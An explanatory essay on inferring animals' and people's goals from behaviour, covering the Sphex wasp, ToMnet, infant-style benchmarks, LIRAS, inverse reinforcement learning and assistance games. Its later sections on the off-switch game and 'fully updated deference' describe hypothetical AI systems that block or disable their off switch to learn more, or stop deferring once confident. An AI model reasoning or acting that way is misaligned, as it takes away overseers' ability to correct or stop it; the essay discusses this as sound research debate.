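The most famous example of behaviour that only looks purposeful is that of the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket for its young to eat, drags it to the burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the usual story, this happened forty times in a row. Dennett used the story repeatedly over three decades, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that seems intelligent.

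*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that a wasp repeated its routine forty times. Fabre also reported that wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Two American naturalists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tested a wasp that did the same after four to seven attempts. A popular science book of 1931 included the Peckhams' result, but the 1963 book that Dennett and others quoted left it out.

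In the most thorough test that Keijzer found, Jane Brockmann studied 31 wasps in 1985, moving the prey up to 15 times. Twelve wasps repeated the check every time, ten dragged the prey straight in at some point, five stopped looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So wasps commonly repeat the check, but many eventually skip it.

Putting the prey back in place and going into the burrow again may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so going in again gets them into position to pull the prey in. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in place helped to stop it getting stuck in the entrance.

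Even if the check were completely rigid, we could infer little from it about the rest of the wasp's behaviour. The ethologist Gerard Baerends studied a related wasp that supplies several nests with caterpillars over several days. He used plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside, and the wasp adjusted how many it brought according to what it found on an inspection visit. This adjustment could also come from a fixed rule such as "bring more when there are few left", but it is much more relevant than the repeated checks to whether the wasp is trying to feed its young.

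### How much should an observer attribute?

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do, a rule that became known as *Morgan's canon*. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had seen the dog discover the trick by accident and get better at it over many attempts, though a visitor might have thought that Tony understood latches.

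Critics object that the canon biases scientists towards mechanistic explanations. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that denying an animal a mental state it has is as much an error as crediting it with one it lacks. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls such denial "anthropodenial". Keijzer's history supports the critics, since it shows that scientists and philosophers kept repeating the half of Fabre's findings that made behaviour look mechanical and forgot the other half. But people also make the opposite error, as when Heider and Simmel's students described a cardboard triangle as a bully.

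The usual reading of a devaluation test has a similar bias, because it treats habit as the default explanation when behaviour doesn't change. Someone who still wanted a snack could therefore be classified as acting out of habit. A fairer approach is to work out how likely the result would be under each explanation, including that devaluation failed. If the result is about equally likely under each, it provides very little evidence for choosing between them, and applying the canon doesn't add any.

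Some philosophers doubt that animals have thoughts with any definite content. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a different tree. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak. Donald Davidson asked whether it thinks the cat is up the oak, up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. He argued that a creature without language can't have beliefs at all, partly because having a belief requires understanding that it could be false.

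Experiments can answer some of Davidson's questions. Rescorla's rats earned pellets with one action and sugar water with another. After one of these rewards was paired with illness, the rats less often performed the action that had earned it. "It wants food" is therefore too vague a description of a rat's goal. The experiment doesn't show that a rat has a concept of sugar, but to predict its choices, an observer needs only the distinctions that affect its behaviour.

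### Finding these tests in nature

An AI system that learns from recordings can't spoil an animal's food or guarantee it a meal. Hours of undisturbed behaviour may include no equivalent event, though some natural events come close.

| Test | Natural event | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluation | A bird falls ill after eating one kind of berry | It is too weak to forage |
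| Contingency degradation | A storm brings down so much fruit that climbing is unnecessary | The animal is full |
| Guaranteed outcome | A parent returns to find that its mate has just fed the chicks | It hunts only when chicks call |
| Undone progress | A wasp's prey slides down a sandy slope | The wasp was about to change its grip anyway |
| Function against goal | A cuckoo lays an egg in a warbler's nest | The warbler can't tell the eggs apart |

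Keijzer describes a wasp, studied by Walter Teschner, whose caterpillar slid down a slope six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped the caterpillar in the middle, held it in place with its legs while turning round, and pulled it in.

To use events like these, the observer should look at what the animal does before it meets the changed outcome again. If the bird avoids the berry bush on its first trip after recovering, that is evidence that it had been going there for the berries. If it stops only after tasting another berry, a weakened habit would explain the change equally well. The observer also needs a comparison, such as whether the bird still visits bushes with other berries.

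The labyrinth recordings contain something like devaluation, because a mouse is less thirsty after it drinks. But the spout also gave no more water for 90 seconds, so a mouse that left might have had enough or might have learned that waiting was pointless. Comparing trips early and late in the night, all starting after the 90 seconds were up, would help, although late in the night the mouse would also be more tired and know the maze better. A simpler test would be to give half of the trained mice a long drink before they went in and see where they went first.

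## Can neural networks learn to read intent without a built-in theory of agents?

Every method so far requires a person to specify how the animal chooses, whether as a softmax, a limited search or a list of possible errors. A neural network trained on the behaviour of enough agents in enough environments might instead learn how agents usually behave, and then predict what a new agent will do from a short sample of its behaviour.

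### A network that watches other agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced an observer of this kind, called ToMnet. It predicts the behaviour of simulated agents in small grids with walls and coloured objects, and has three parts. The *character net* turns each of an agent's past trips into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarise that agent. The *mental state net* summarises what the agent has done so far on its current trip. The *prediction net* uses both summaries and the current state of the grid to give probabilities for the agent's next move, the object it will end up at and the squares it will visit.

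ToMnet is given no definition of a goal and is trained only to make good predictions. Memorising routes doesn't help, because each trip takes place in a new grid, but keeping track of which object an agent goes to helps a lot.

In one experiment, 80% of the agents lost almost no reward by moving, so they went to their favourite of four objects. The other 20% were "lazy" agents, which lost so much that they generally went to the nearest one. If an agent goes to a green object that is also the nearest, it is about equally likely to be lazy or ordinary. A lazy agent would almost always make this choice, while ordinary agents are four times as common but would make it only about a quarter of the time, when their favourite happened to be nearest. If an agent instead passes nearer objects to reach an orange one, it is almost certainly an ordinary agent whose favourite is orange. After a single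 trip, ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern. It predicted that in a new grid the first agent would generally go to whatever was close, and the second would head for orange from anywhere.

The network learned how common laziness was from the agents it had watched. This experience replaces a planner, and it can be wrong in a similar way. Rabinowitz and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. They found that a network predicted new agents better when those agents came from the population it had trained on. But the same design could learn about agents that couldn't see or had no memory, without anyone writing a new model for them.

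### The false-belief test

In the Sally-Anne test, a child sees one person put an object down and leave, and then sees another person move it. When asked where the first person will look for the object, a child who understands that people can have false beliefs will choose the original place.

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave their neural network, ToMnet, a version of the false-belief test. An agent passed its favourite object, a blue square, on the way to a star that it had to visit first. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two grid cells in each direction. If the swap happened within view, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the blue square's old position. If it happened out of view, the agent's next move was unaffected. ToMnet could see the whole grid, but it correctly predicted that the agent would act on outdated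 information. However, it overestimated how much distant swaps affected the agent.

The pattern was much the same when ToMnet had never seen a swap in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an observer can develop an implicit understanding of false beliefs just by watching competent agents that can't see everything. A simpler explanation is that ToMnet had learned how little distant objects affect an agent's next move. When the agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet inferred this from their past behaviour and adjusted its predictions, but it could have done so by learning a different distance for each kind of agent. Testing ToMnet on a nearby swap hidden behind a screen would help to distinguish the two explanations.

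They also trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. This worked, but they doubt that it would scale, because it requires access to what other agents believe. An observer could ask people for such reports but could not get them from mice.

### Tests made for infants

ToMnet was tested on agents in the same kind of grid as its training agents. Two benchmarks from 2021 used the design of infant experiments to test whether networks could handle less familiar situations. Each test first shows the network an agent behaving consistently, then one expected and one surprising continuation. The network passes if its prediction error is larger for the surprising one, so guessing scores 50%.

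*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses 3D animations in which simple shapes cross ramps, walls and gaps to reach objects. Some trials test whether the observer expects an agent to keep its preference when the objects change places, or to stop jumping when there is nothing to jump over. Others test whether the observer infers a hidden obstacle from a detour, or a stronger preference from a harder climb. The researchers compared an extended ToMnet with an inverse-planning model that had a physics simulator and assumed that agents weigh rewards against effort.

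| Training | Extended ToMnet | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Included every type of trial | 90% | 96% |
| Left out the type being tested | 65% | 94% |
| Left out the whole scenario being tested | 71% | 94% |

When the test resembled its training, the network scored 90%, close to the 91% scored by a single adult. But that 90% was partly due to a shortcut. In some trials, the object that the agent liked less was also harder to reach. The network scored 100% on these, and Shu and colleagues think it was just predicting that agents avoid difficult obstacles. When both objects were equally hard to reach, so that only the agent's past choices could help, the network scored 57% and 67% on the two types of trial.

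The network's worst result was on trials where the surprising agent passed straight through a wall. Without trials of this type in its training, it scored 5%, meaning that its predicted path was closer to the impossible one in 19 cases out of 20. The inverse-planning model scored 100%, but it had the advantage of a physics simulator that represented walls as solid. Both models received the exact position of everything in the scene, which an observer of real animals would have to work out.

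In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) used flat shapes seen from above. They trained three networks, with designs inspired by ToMnet, on up to 28,000 simple episodes. The test required the networks to combine what they had learned from different episodes. For example, some training episodes showed an agent consistently choosing the same one of two objects right beside it, and others showed an agent crossing the grid to a single object. In the test, the agent had to cross the grid to one of two objects. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) later showed some of the test videos to 11-month-olds.

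| What the observer should expect | Scores of the three networks | Did infants look longer at the surprising outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants an object, not a place | 26%, 48%, 48% | Yes |
| A new agent may want something else | 49%, 48%, 50% | No clear difference |
| An efficient agent stays efficient | 99%, 99%, 100% | Yes |
| An agent fetches a key only when a barrier is in the way | 67%, 78%, 80% | No clear difference |

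(The scores for efficiency are from trials in which the two paths took equally long.)

In about 70% of preference trials, two of the networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third treated the object's usual place as the goal, so it did worse than guessing. The results with the key also overstate the networks' ability. They scored at least 98% when there was no barrier, but only 47% to 63% when some trials had a barrier that made the key necessary. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the rule that agents go straight to the object.

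The benchmark's designers based every task on an ability infants had shown in earlier experiments, but the infants tested on it showed clear expectations in only two of the six tasks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as the infants never having handled a key like the one in the videos. They also report that an imaginary observer who found every outcome equally surprising would match the infants' pattern of surprise more closely than the networks did. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the infants' looking times differed so little between outcomes that such an observer was bound to be close.

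So unlike the networks, the infants could recognise that an agent's goal was a particular object. The comparison is uneven in both directions, though. The infants needed only eight short videos to form an expectation, but they had spent 11 months among people and solid objects, while the networks had seen almost nothing but shapes in grids.

### Language and vision-language models

Models trained on much of the internet learn from far more data about people, but early ones still struggled to infer goals from video. *MMToM-QA*, a 2024 benchmark, has 600 questions about what people in videos believe and want. According to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), GPT-4V did very well when the person's beliefs were true but failed systematically on goals and false beliefs.

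By October 2026, PIP-ToM, a system based on the slightly newer GPT-4o, had scored 95% on the same benchmark, compared with 93% for people. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person has seen, heard and done, and uses an event to infer someone's beliefs only if that person had access to it. It then compares the possible answers with a probabilistic model, rather than having GPT-4o answer directly. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 1.3% on one set of questions about goals when it answered directly. Guessing would have scored much higher, so the model was probably making the same mistake nearly every time.

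A test with 50 written scenarios suggests that this sort of mistake might be treating the system's own knowledge as a character's. Liao and colleagues moved an object while a character wasn't looking, then asked where the object was and where the character thought it was. Without the separate records, their system always answered the first question correctly but got the second right only 22% of the time. With the records, it got the second right 99% of the time.

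The best evidence about real people's goals comes from recordings that 348 people made with wearable devices, described in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025). Given the video, sound and other context, the best vision-language model chose the wearer's goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When the models had to name a goal without a list, as an observer in the real world usually must, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. These results are from mid-2025, and newer models would probably do better.

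Progress has been uneven, at least in text. In *OmniToM* (2026), which tests whether models can state characters' beliefs, GPT-5's scores mostly fall between 73% and 96%. But in *Jev-ToM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna got only 24% of questions about beliefs in conversations exactly right, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5, which is several years older. GPT-5.6 Luna got 98% of the control questions right. Neither test involves watching anyone act, so both are only indirect evidence about reading goals from behaviour.

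### Letting a language model write the planner

Inverse planning is good at working out goals, but somebody has to write a model of each new situation. Language models can write such models quickly. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) combines inverse planning with language models in a method called LIRAS.

A language model reads a description of the situation and writes its rules, such as "a blue key opens a blue door", as a short program. It then writes what the agent might want, what the agent can see and how much effort each action might take. A vision-language model converts each frame of the video into the same notation, one grid square at a time. Finally, an ordinary program uses Bayes' rule to find which goals, beliefs and levels of effort best explain the agent's moves, assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

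The idea grew out of narrower combinations of language models and inverse planning. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to estimate how likely a player with a given plan would be to say something like "pass me the blue key". The resulting judgements about the player's goal correlated with people's at 0.97. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate statements about a player's beliefs into logic, which inverse planning could then evaluate. In both cases, researchers still wrote the rules of the game themselves.

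The researchers tested LIRAS on the food trucks, on an astronaut crossing different kinds of ground to collect packages, and on versions of the maze with doors, keys and gems. The table shows correlations with people's judgements. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, for all its reading and writing. In the column headed "No Bayesian step", Gemini wrote the same model of the situation but answered the questions itself.

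| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | OpenAI o3 alone | No Bayesian step | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: effort of walking | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gems: usual rules | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gems: each door needs two keys | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
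| Gems: keys can be reused | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.12 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| Gems: two players | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The Bayesian step made the difference for Gemini, which couldn't work out what the agent's moves implied even with a complete written model of the situation. But Ying and colleagues didn't run this test on o3, a model trained to reason at length. On its own, o3 scored slightly higher than LIRAS in three rows of the results table, although they write in their abstract that LIRAS did better "across all domains". These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the gem tasks, the judgements of one half of the human group correlated with those of the other half at between 0.73 and 0.80, so neither system had much room to do better except when keys could be reused.

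In one of those mazes, a player takes a blue key from the top right. If each key works only once, this choice suggests that the player wants gem B, because other blue keys are closer for a player heading elsewhere. If keys can be reused, the same key would also open the two doors on the way to gem A. In that case, people and LIRAS judged A and B about equally likely, but the language models still favoured B.

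Automation seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. On the food trucks, LIRAS did about as well on beliefs as the model that Baker and colleagues had written by hand, but fell short of its 0.91 on desires, though they had used slightly fewer scenarios. LIRAS also needs a grid, a list of possible actions and clearly stated rules, including ones that people would normally leave unsaid, such as that people can't walk through buildings. And it still has a built-in theory of agents. The language model fills in the details, but LIRAS always treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational, so it should make the same errors about systematic biases as other inverse planners. These errors wouldn't show up in the scores if people make them too.

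### Does a good predictor contain a model of goals?

One reason to think neural networks can learn to read intent this way is that goals are often the easiest way to predict behaviour in new places. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited ToMnet's summary of each agent to two numbers and plotted them, agents with the same favourite object appeared close together. This happened even when the network was trained only to predict the next move, without being given the information that agents had favourites.

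The summaries also affected the predictions. Among agents that could see but had no memory, ToMnet's summaries fell into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. They fed the average summary of each group into the prediction net, which predicted that the agent would follow the walls anticlockwise when given one average and clockwise when given the other. This is better evidence that a network uses information than finding the information inside it. It also shows that a summary can hold something other than a goal, in this case a policy such as following the left-hand wall. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) argues that language models have internal representations of what different people believe.

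The failures on the infant-style tests, by contrast, are evidence that the networks did not represent goals. A network that represented an agent as wanting the red object should still predict that the agent will go there when the object is further away. But a network can represent the goal and still make a wrong prediction. The network that predicted a path through the wall may have represented where the agent was going, but not that walls are solid. The preference test in the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark* is stronger evidence, because the networks were good at finding short paths but still did not use the agent's earlier choices. Even there, Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the longer videos may have contributed to the failure.

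Language models may only be repeating what usually happens in stories and puzzles. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman reported that the models of the time failed theory-of-mind questions when the questions were trivially altered. The changed rules in the gem mazes are a similar test, and o3's results were mixed. Its agreement with people fell from 0.73 to 0.52 when keys could be reused, but held up when doors needed two keys or a key of another colour. A model that relied only on how keys normally work should have done badly on all three. It seems more likely that o3 could reason about what a player was trying to do, but not reliably.

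Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that people understand each other without modelling neurons, and that we judge a person's understanding of others by how well it helps them predict and plan. By that standard, whether a network has a model of goals depends on how accurate its predictions remain when circumstances change. The inverse-planning models have done better on this so far, but mostly in tests where the agents were close to rational, as the models assume. Nobody has run the same comparison on animals with strong habits, where a learned predictor might do better.

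Better prediction still wouldn't separate what an agent wants from its mistakes, as with Nora and her alarm. Rabinowitz and colleagues could tell that ToMnet's summaries matched the agents' favourite objects because they had assigned those favourites. Nobody has a list of real mice's goals to check against. Researchers could train a network on simulated mice whose goals they had chosen and then use it on real ones, but they would first have to write a planner that determines how a simulated mouse with a given goal behaves.

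## Can an AI system adopt the goals it infers?

A system can have an accurate model of someone's goal without pursuing it. ToMnet predicted which object an agent would go to but did not help it get there, and a chess program that worked out its opponent's plan would use that knowledge to win. For a system to act on an inferred goal, its designers have to connect the model to its choice of actions.

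Suppose a household robot watches Maya make herself a coffee at eight every morning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of morning coffee to show why the robot shouldn't copy her reward function unchanged. The robot would then want coffee for itself, when it should want Maya to have coffee.

### Copying, optimising and assisting

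The table shows three ways of getting from Maya's behaviour to the robot's. Suppose that one morning there is only decaf left.

| Method | What the robot learns | What it might do with only decaf left |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the policy | What Maya does in each situation | Go through the usual motions with the decaf |
| Optimising the inferred reward | One best guess at what she wants, such as caffeine | Make her strong tea without asking |
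| Assisting while uncertain | How likely it is that she wants caffeine, the taste or just a hot drink | Ask her |

A robot that copies Maya doesn't need a theory of what she wants, but it also copies her mistakes. Its own mistakes can build up too, because a small slip may lead to a situation Maya was never in, where it has nothing to copy. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length quadruples the error.

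A copied policy can also be much bigger than a reward function, as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) explains. The correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three exits from each, a policy table needs 3 million entries to cover every destination, while a reward table needs 3,000.

A robot that optimises an inferred reward can do better than the person it watched, and can sometimes cope with a new environment. But it treats its best guess about the reward as certain, and a wrong guess can lead to bad results, as it did for Nora's helper.

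### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the third method exact with what is now usually called an *assistance game*. It is an MDP with two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state s and choose actions, a_H and a_R, and both receive the same reward,

$$R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$$

where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values. The robot's aim is always to get the human as much reward as possible, and only its beliefs about θ change.

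Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP in which each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of θ. The robot doesn't have to remember everything that has happened, because its current beliefs about θ are enough. The result assumes that the two players can agree on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for people.

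Apprenticeship learning is a special case in which the human demonstrates and the robot then works alone. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If the human ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

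People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to behave differently than they would if they were only doing the task. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. A mouse in a maze isn't trying to teach anyone, so people observing animals lack this source of information.

### When is it worth asking?

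In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant is uncertain how much the booking is worth to her, and treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely. It can book the hotel immediately, or propose it and follow her decision.

Booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she likes the idea, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because her veto prevents a 40% chance of losing 20 on average.

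For any proposal with an uncertain value U, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The left side is the value of asking someone who always answers correctly, and the right side is the value of the assistant's best choice without asking. The two are equal only if the assistant is sure that the proposal isn't harmful, or sure that it isn't beneficial.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply goal inference to switching a robot off. A robot that treats a human's use of the switch as evidence about what the human wants has a reason to leave the switch working. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident about what the human wants, and it can disappear if the human makes mistakes. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

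Neth shows that this can take only a few mistakes. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, so the assistant is already 90% sure that the user will like it. The last column comes from the same calculation, with a chance that she answers the opposite of what she wants.

| Possible value of the hotel | Book straight away | Ask first | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
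| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

People mishear questions and sometimes deceive themselves about what they want, so an error rate above 1.2% is plausible. A confident assistant would also stop asking if the user's annoyance at each question exceeded 0.5.

Designers could make the assistant less confident than its evidence justifies. It would then ask more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it would also be less useful, especially when it had many options. Neth adds that some reasonable ways of making decisions, such as giving extra weight to the worst outcome, can lead an assistant to avoid information altogether.

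### Does the deference last?

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that uncertainty gives a system a reason to learn what people want, but not a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose a system has narrowed down what Maya wants to two equally likely possibilities, and no plan serves both. If it guesses, the result is worth either 100 or 0 to her, an average of 50. If it lets her switch it off, she does the job herself and gets 60, which is better than guessing. But the system could also block the switch, find out which possibility is right, and get her 100. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to block the switch from the start.

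Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of this problem. In their game, the robot learns only from the human's decision about the switch. They warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do.

Blocking the switch would be good for Maya if one of the two possibilities were right, but dangerous if both were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is uncertain only about the colour. Once it learns their favourite colour, it has no further reason to listen to them.

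Russell replied that nobody should build a system with such a narrow prior. A system with a broad prior would never be certain, and would keep asking before doing anything that might be harmful. He also argued that a small error would be tolerable, since people who got 99.9% of the possible value would probably still be better off than without the system.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that a system stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any rule that people now know how to write to settle on something far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is mainly about whether a system could form a wrong model that no evidence would correct.

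Earlier results suggest it could. More observation of Nora would not correct a system that started with the wrong assumptions about her mistakes. The 99.9% figure also measures the error by the value people lose, and a small error in the observer's model can cause a large loss.

A powerful system can make that loss worse. Suppose someone's ideal room temperature is 21°C, and their loss at any other temperature is the square of the difference. A system that has seen them turn the heating up from 16°C to 18°C, and later to 20°C, might infer that warmer is always better. If it then ran the heating at full power, the loss would be 1 with a heater that can only reach 22°C and 400 with one that can reach 41°C, even though the inferred reward is equally wrong in both cases. The system could ask before going above 20°C, but it would have no reason to unless it had considered that the room might get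 too hot.

### Finding out whom to help

An assistance game specifies for the robot who the human is, whereas PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), a proposal by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, would have an AI system work this out for itself. PreDCA relies on Kosoy's mathematical theory of how a hypothesis about the universe determines which computer programs are running in it. The theory counts human minds as programs.

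The system would go through these steps for each hypothesis:

1. It looks for agents among the programs. Roughly, a program counts as pursuing a goal if few randomly chosen policies would achieve that goal as well as the program does, and if the goal is simple to describe.
2. It picks out its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These should include its programmers and its user.
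3. It classifies the precursors. If some seem to be hostile agents running a simulation to manipulate it, it discards the hypothesis.
4. It combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts to satisfy the result.

Kosoy also suggests a way to single out the user, as the precursor with the closest two-way causal connection to the system.

The proposal is attractive partly because the system would gain nothing by changing what people want, since it would serve the people who existed before it could influence them. For a robot in an assistance game, giving Maya simpler tastes might be easier than satisfying the ones she has. Studying whole programs would also provide evidence about situations people have never faced.

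PreDCA is a mathematical plan that nobody has built. It assumes that people have roughly definite utility functions, that the system's hypotheses become accurate, and that a classifier can tell humans from other agents. Kosoy has no concrete plan for the classifier and warns that the definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. Kosoy also accepts that a system confident in its conclusions would defer to people only as far as the inferred utility function required.

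Under this proposal, the system still has to distinguish what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and that the system could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. In Nora's case, an arbitrary choice could determine whether the system wakes her.

### Learning routes from drivers

Working systems are much less ambitious. The Google Maps project, which Rawat and Rust still described in August 2026 as the largest published use of IRL, optimises an inferred reward. Its researchers fitted 360 million parameters to travellers' trips, and most of these parameters are separate rewards for individual parts of the road network. The researchers compared the model with a system that looked for the fastest route and applied hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

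The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is a relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For drivers worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in a smaller set of cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a gain of about 24%. The average overlap between recommended and actual driving routes rose less, from 69% to 72%, so many of the routes that didn't match before must already have been close.

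These figures measure agreement with travellers, not their satisfaction. The travellers were also using the app's navigation, so some were presumably following its earlier suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

One of these rewards was useful anyway. A road in Nottingham had a gate that was never closed, but the map wrongly listed the road as private, so the old system avoided it. The new model assigned the gated stretch a large positive reward. This reward implied a desire that drivers didn't have, but it compensated for the false belief about the road, and it works as long as the map stays wrong.

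### Learning altruism from players

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to teach an AI system a social value. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. The onions were close to the player's stove but far from the stove of a second cook, who kept asking for help. The player could pass onions across, but this took time. Players didn't know that the second cook was a computer program.

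In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup, and White players gave away 0.14. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The difference was not statistically significant in the last round.

The researchers then used IRL to infer a reward function for each group. The function inferred from Latino players assigned more value to the other cook having an onion, and an AI agent that used it favoured sharing more strongly, both in the original kitchen and in six new ones. The agent also gave away more money in a different game, where it could keep its savings or donate to a poorer agent.

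To transfer the reward to this second game, the researchers had to tell the agent that "the other cook has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has money". Nobody has checked whether the human players would donate in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can use an inferred reward in a new task, but it does not show that the reward captures what either group values.

Unlike Maya's robot, these agents adopted the players' reward functions. That may be appropriate when the players are generous, but an agent trained the same way on selfish players would keep the onions for itself.

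### Preferences that don't stay still

The same experiment shows how quickly behaviour can change. Between the first and last rounds, the players swapped sides and worked at the stove far from the onions. Half were paired with a program that gave them onions, and half with one that didn't. When they returned to the easy side for the last round, those who had received help gave away roughly twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others hardly changed. The estimated change between the two rounds was 0.28 standard deviations. A reward function fitted to the first round would have been out of date a few minutes later.

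Oliveira and colleagues also describe a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The men may have had one stable set of values that led them to act differently in different settings, or they may have formed their preferences in response to the experimenter's description. A system meant to serve such people has to decide which setting's choices to go by.

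In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and other researchers argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They argue that people construct many of their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that a single scale of reward can't represent values that people don't know how to trade off. They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the system follow those standards instead. We similarly expect a doctor to follow the standards of the profession, rather than simply maximise whatever preferences a patient's behaviour seems to reveal.

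The proposal would reduce how much depends on inferring anyone's reward function correctly, but an assistant would still have to infer what a particular request is for. People would also have to agree on the standards, and they might disagree about those as much as they do about Nora.

### What present systems learn from

Language models, the most widely used AI systems, learn mainly from what people write and choose, not from watching what they do. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, which is a form of policy copying. They then train it on example answers, on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better, and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly.

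Learning from judges' choices between answers is the part of a language model's training most like inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A common method assumes, as some IRL methods do, that the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their rewards. Robots and self-driving cars learn more from recorded behaviour, but their developers often train them to copy it without inferring a reward.

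Language models often ask what a user means, but they aren't necessarily playing an assistance game, since training can directly reward asking. Astral Codex Ten points out that there is no obvious place in a neural network's training to insert uncertainty about its own goal. Russell replied that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program explicitly.

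### Whose purposes are they?

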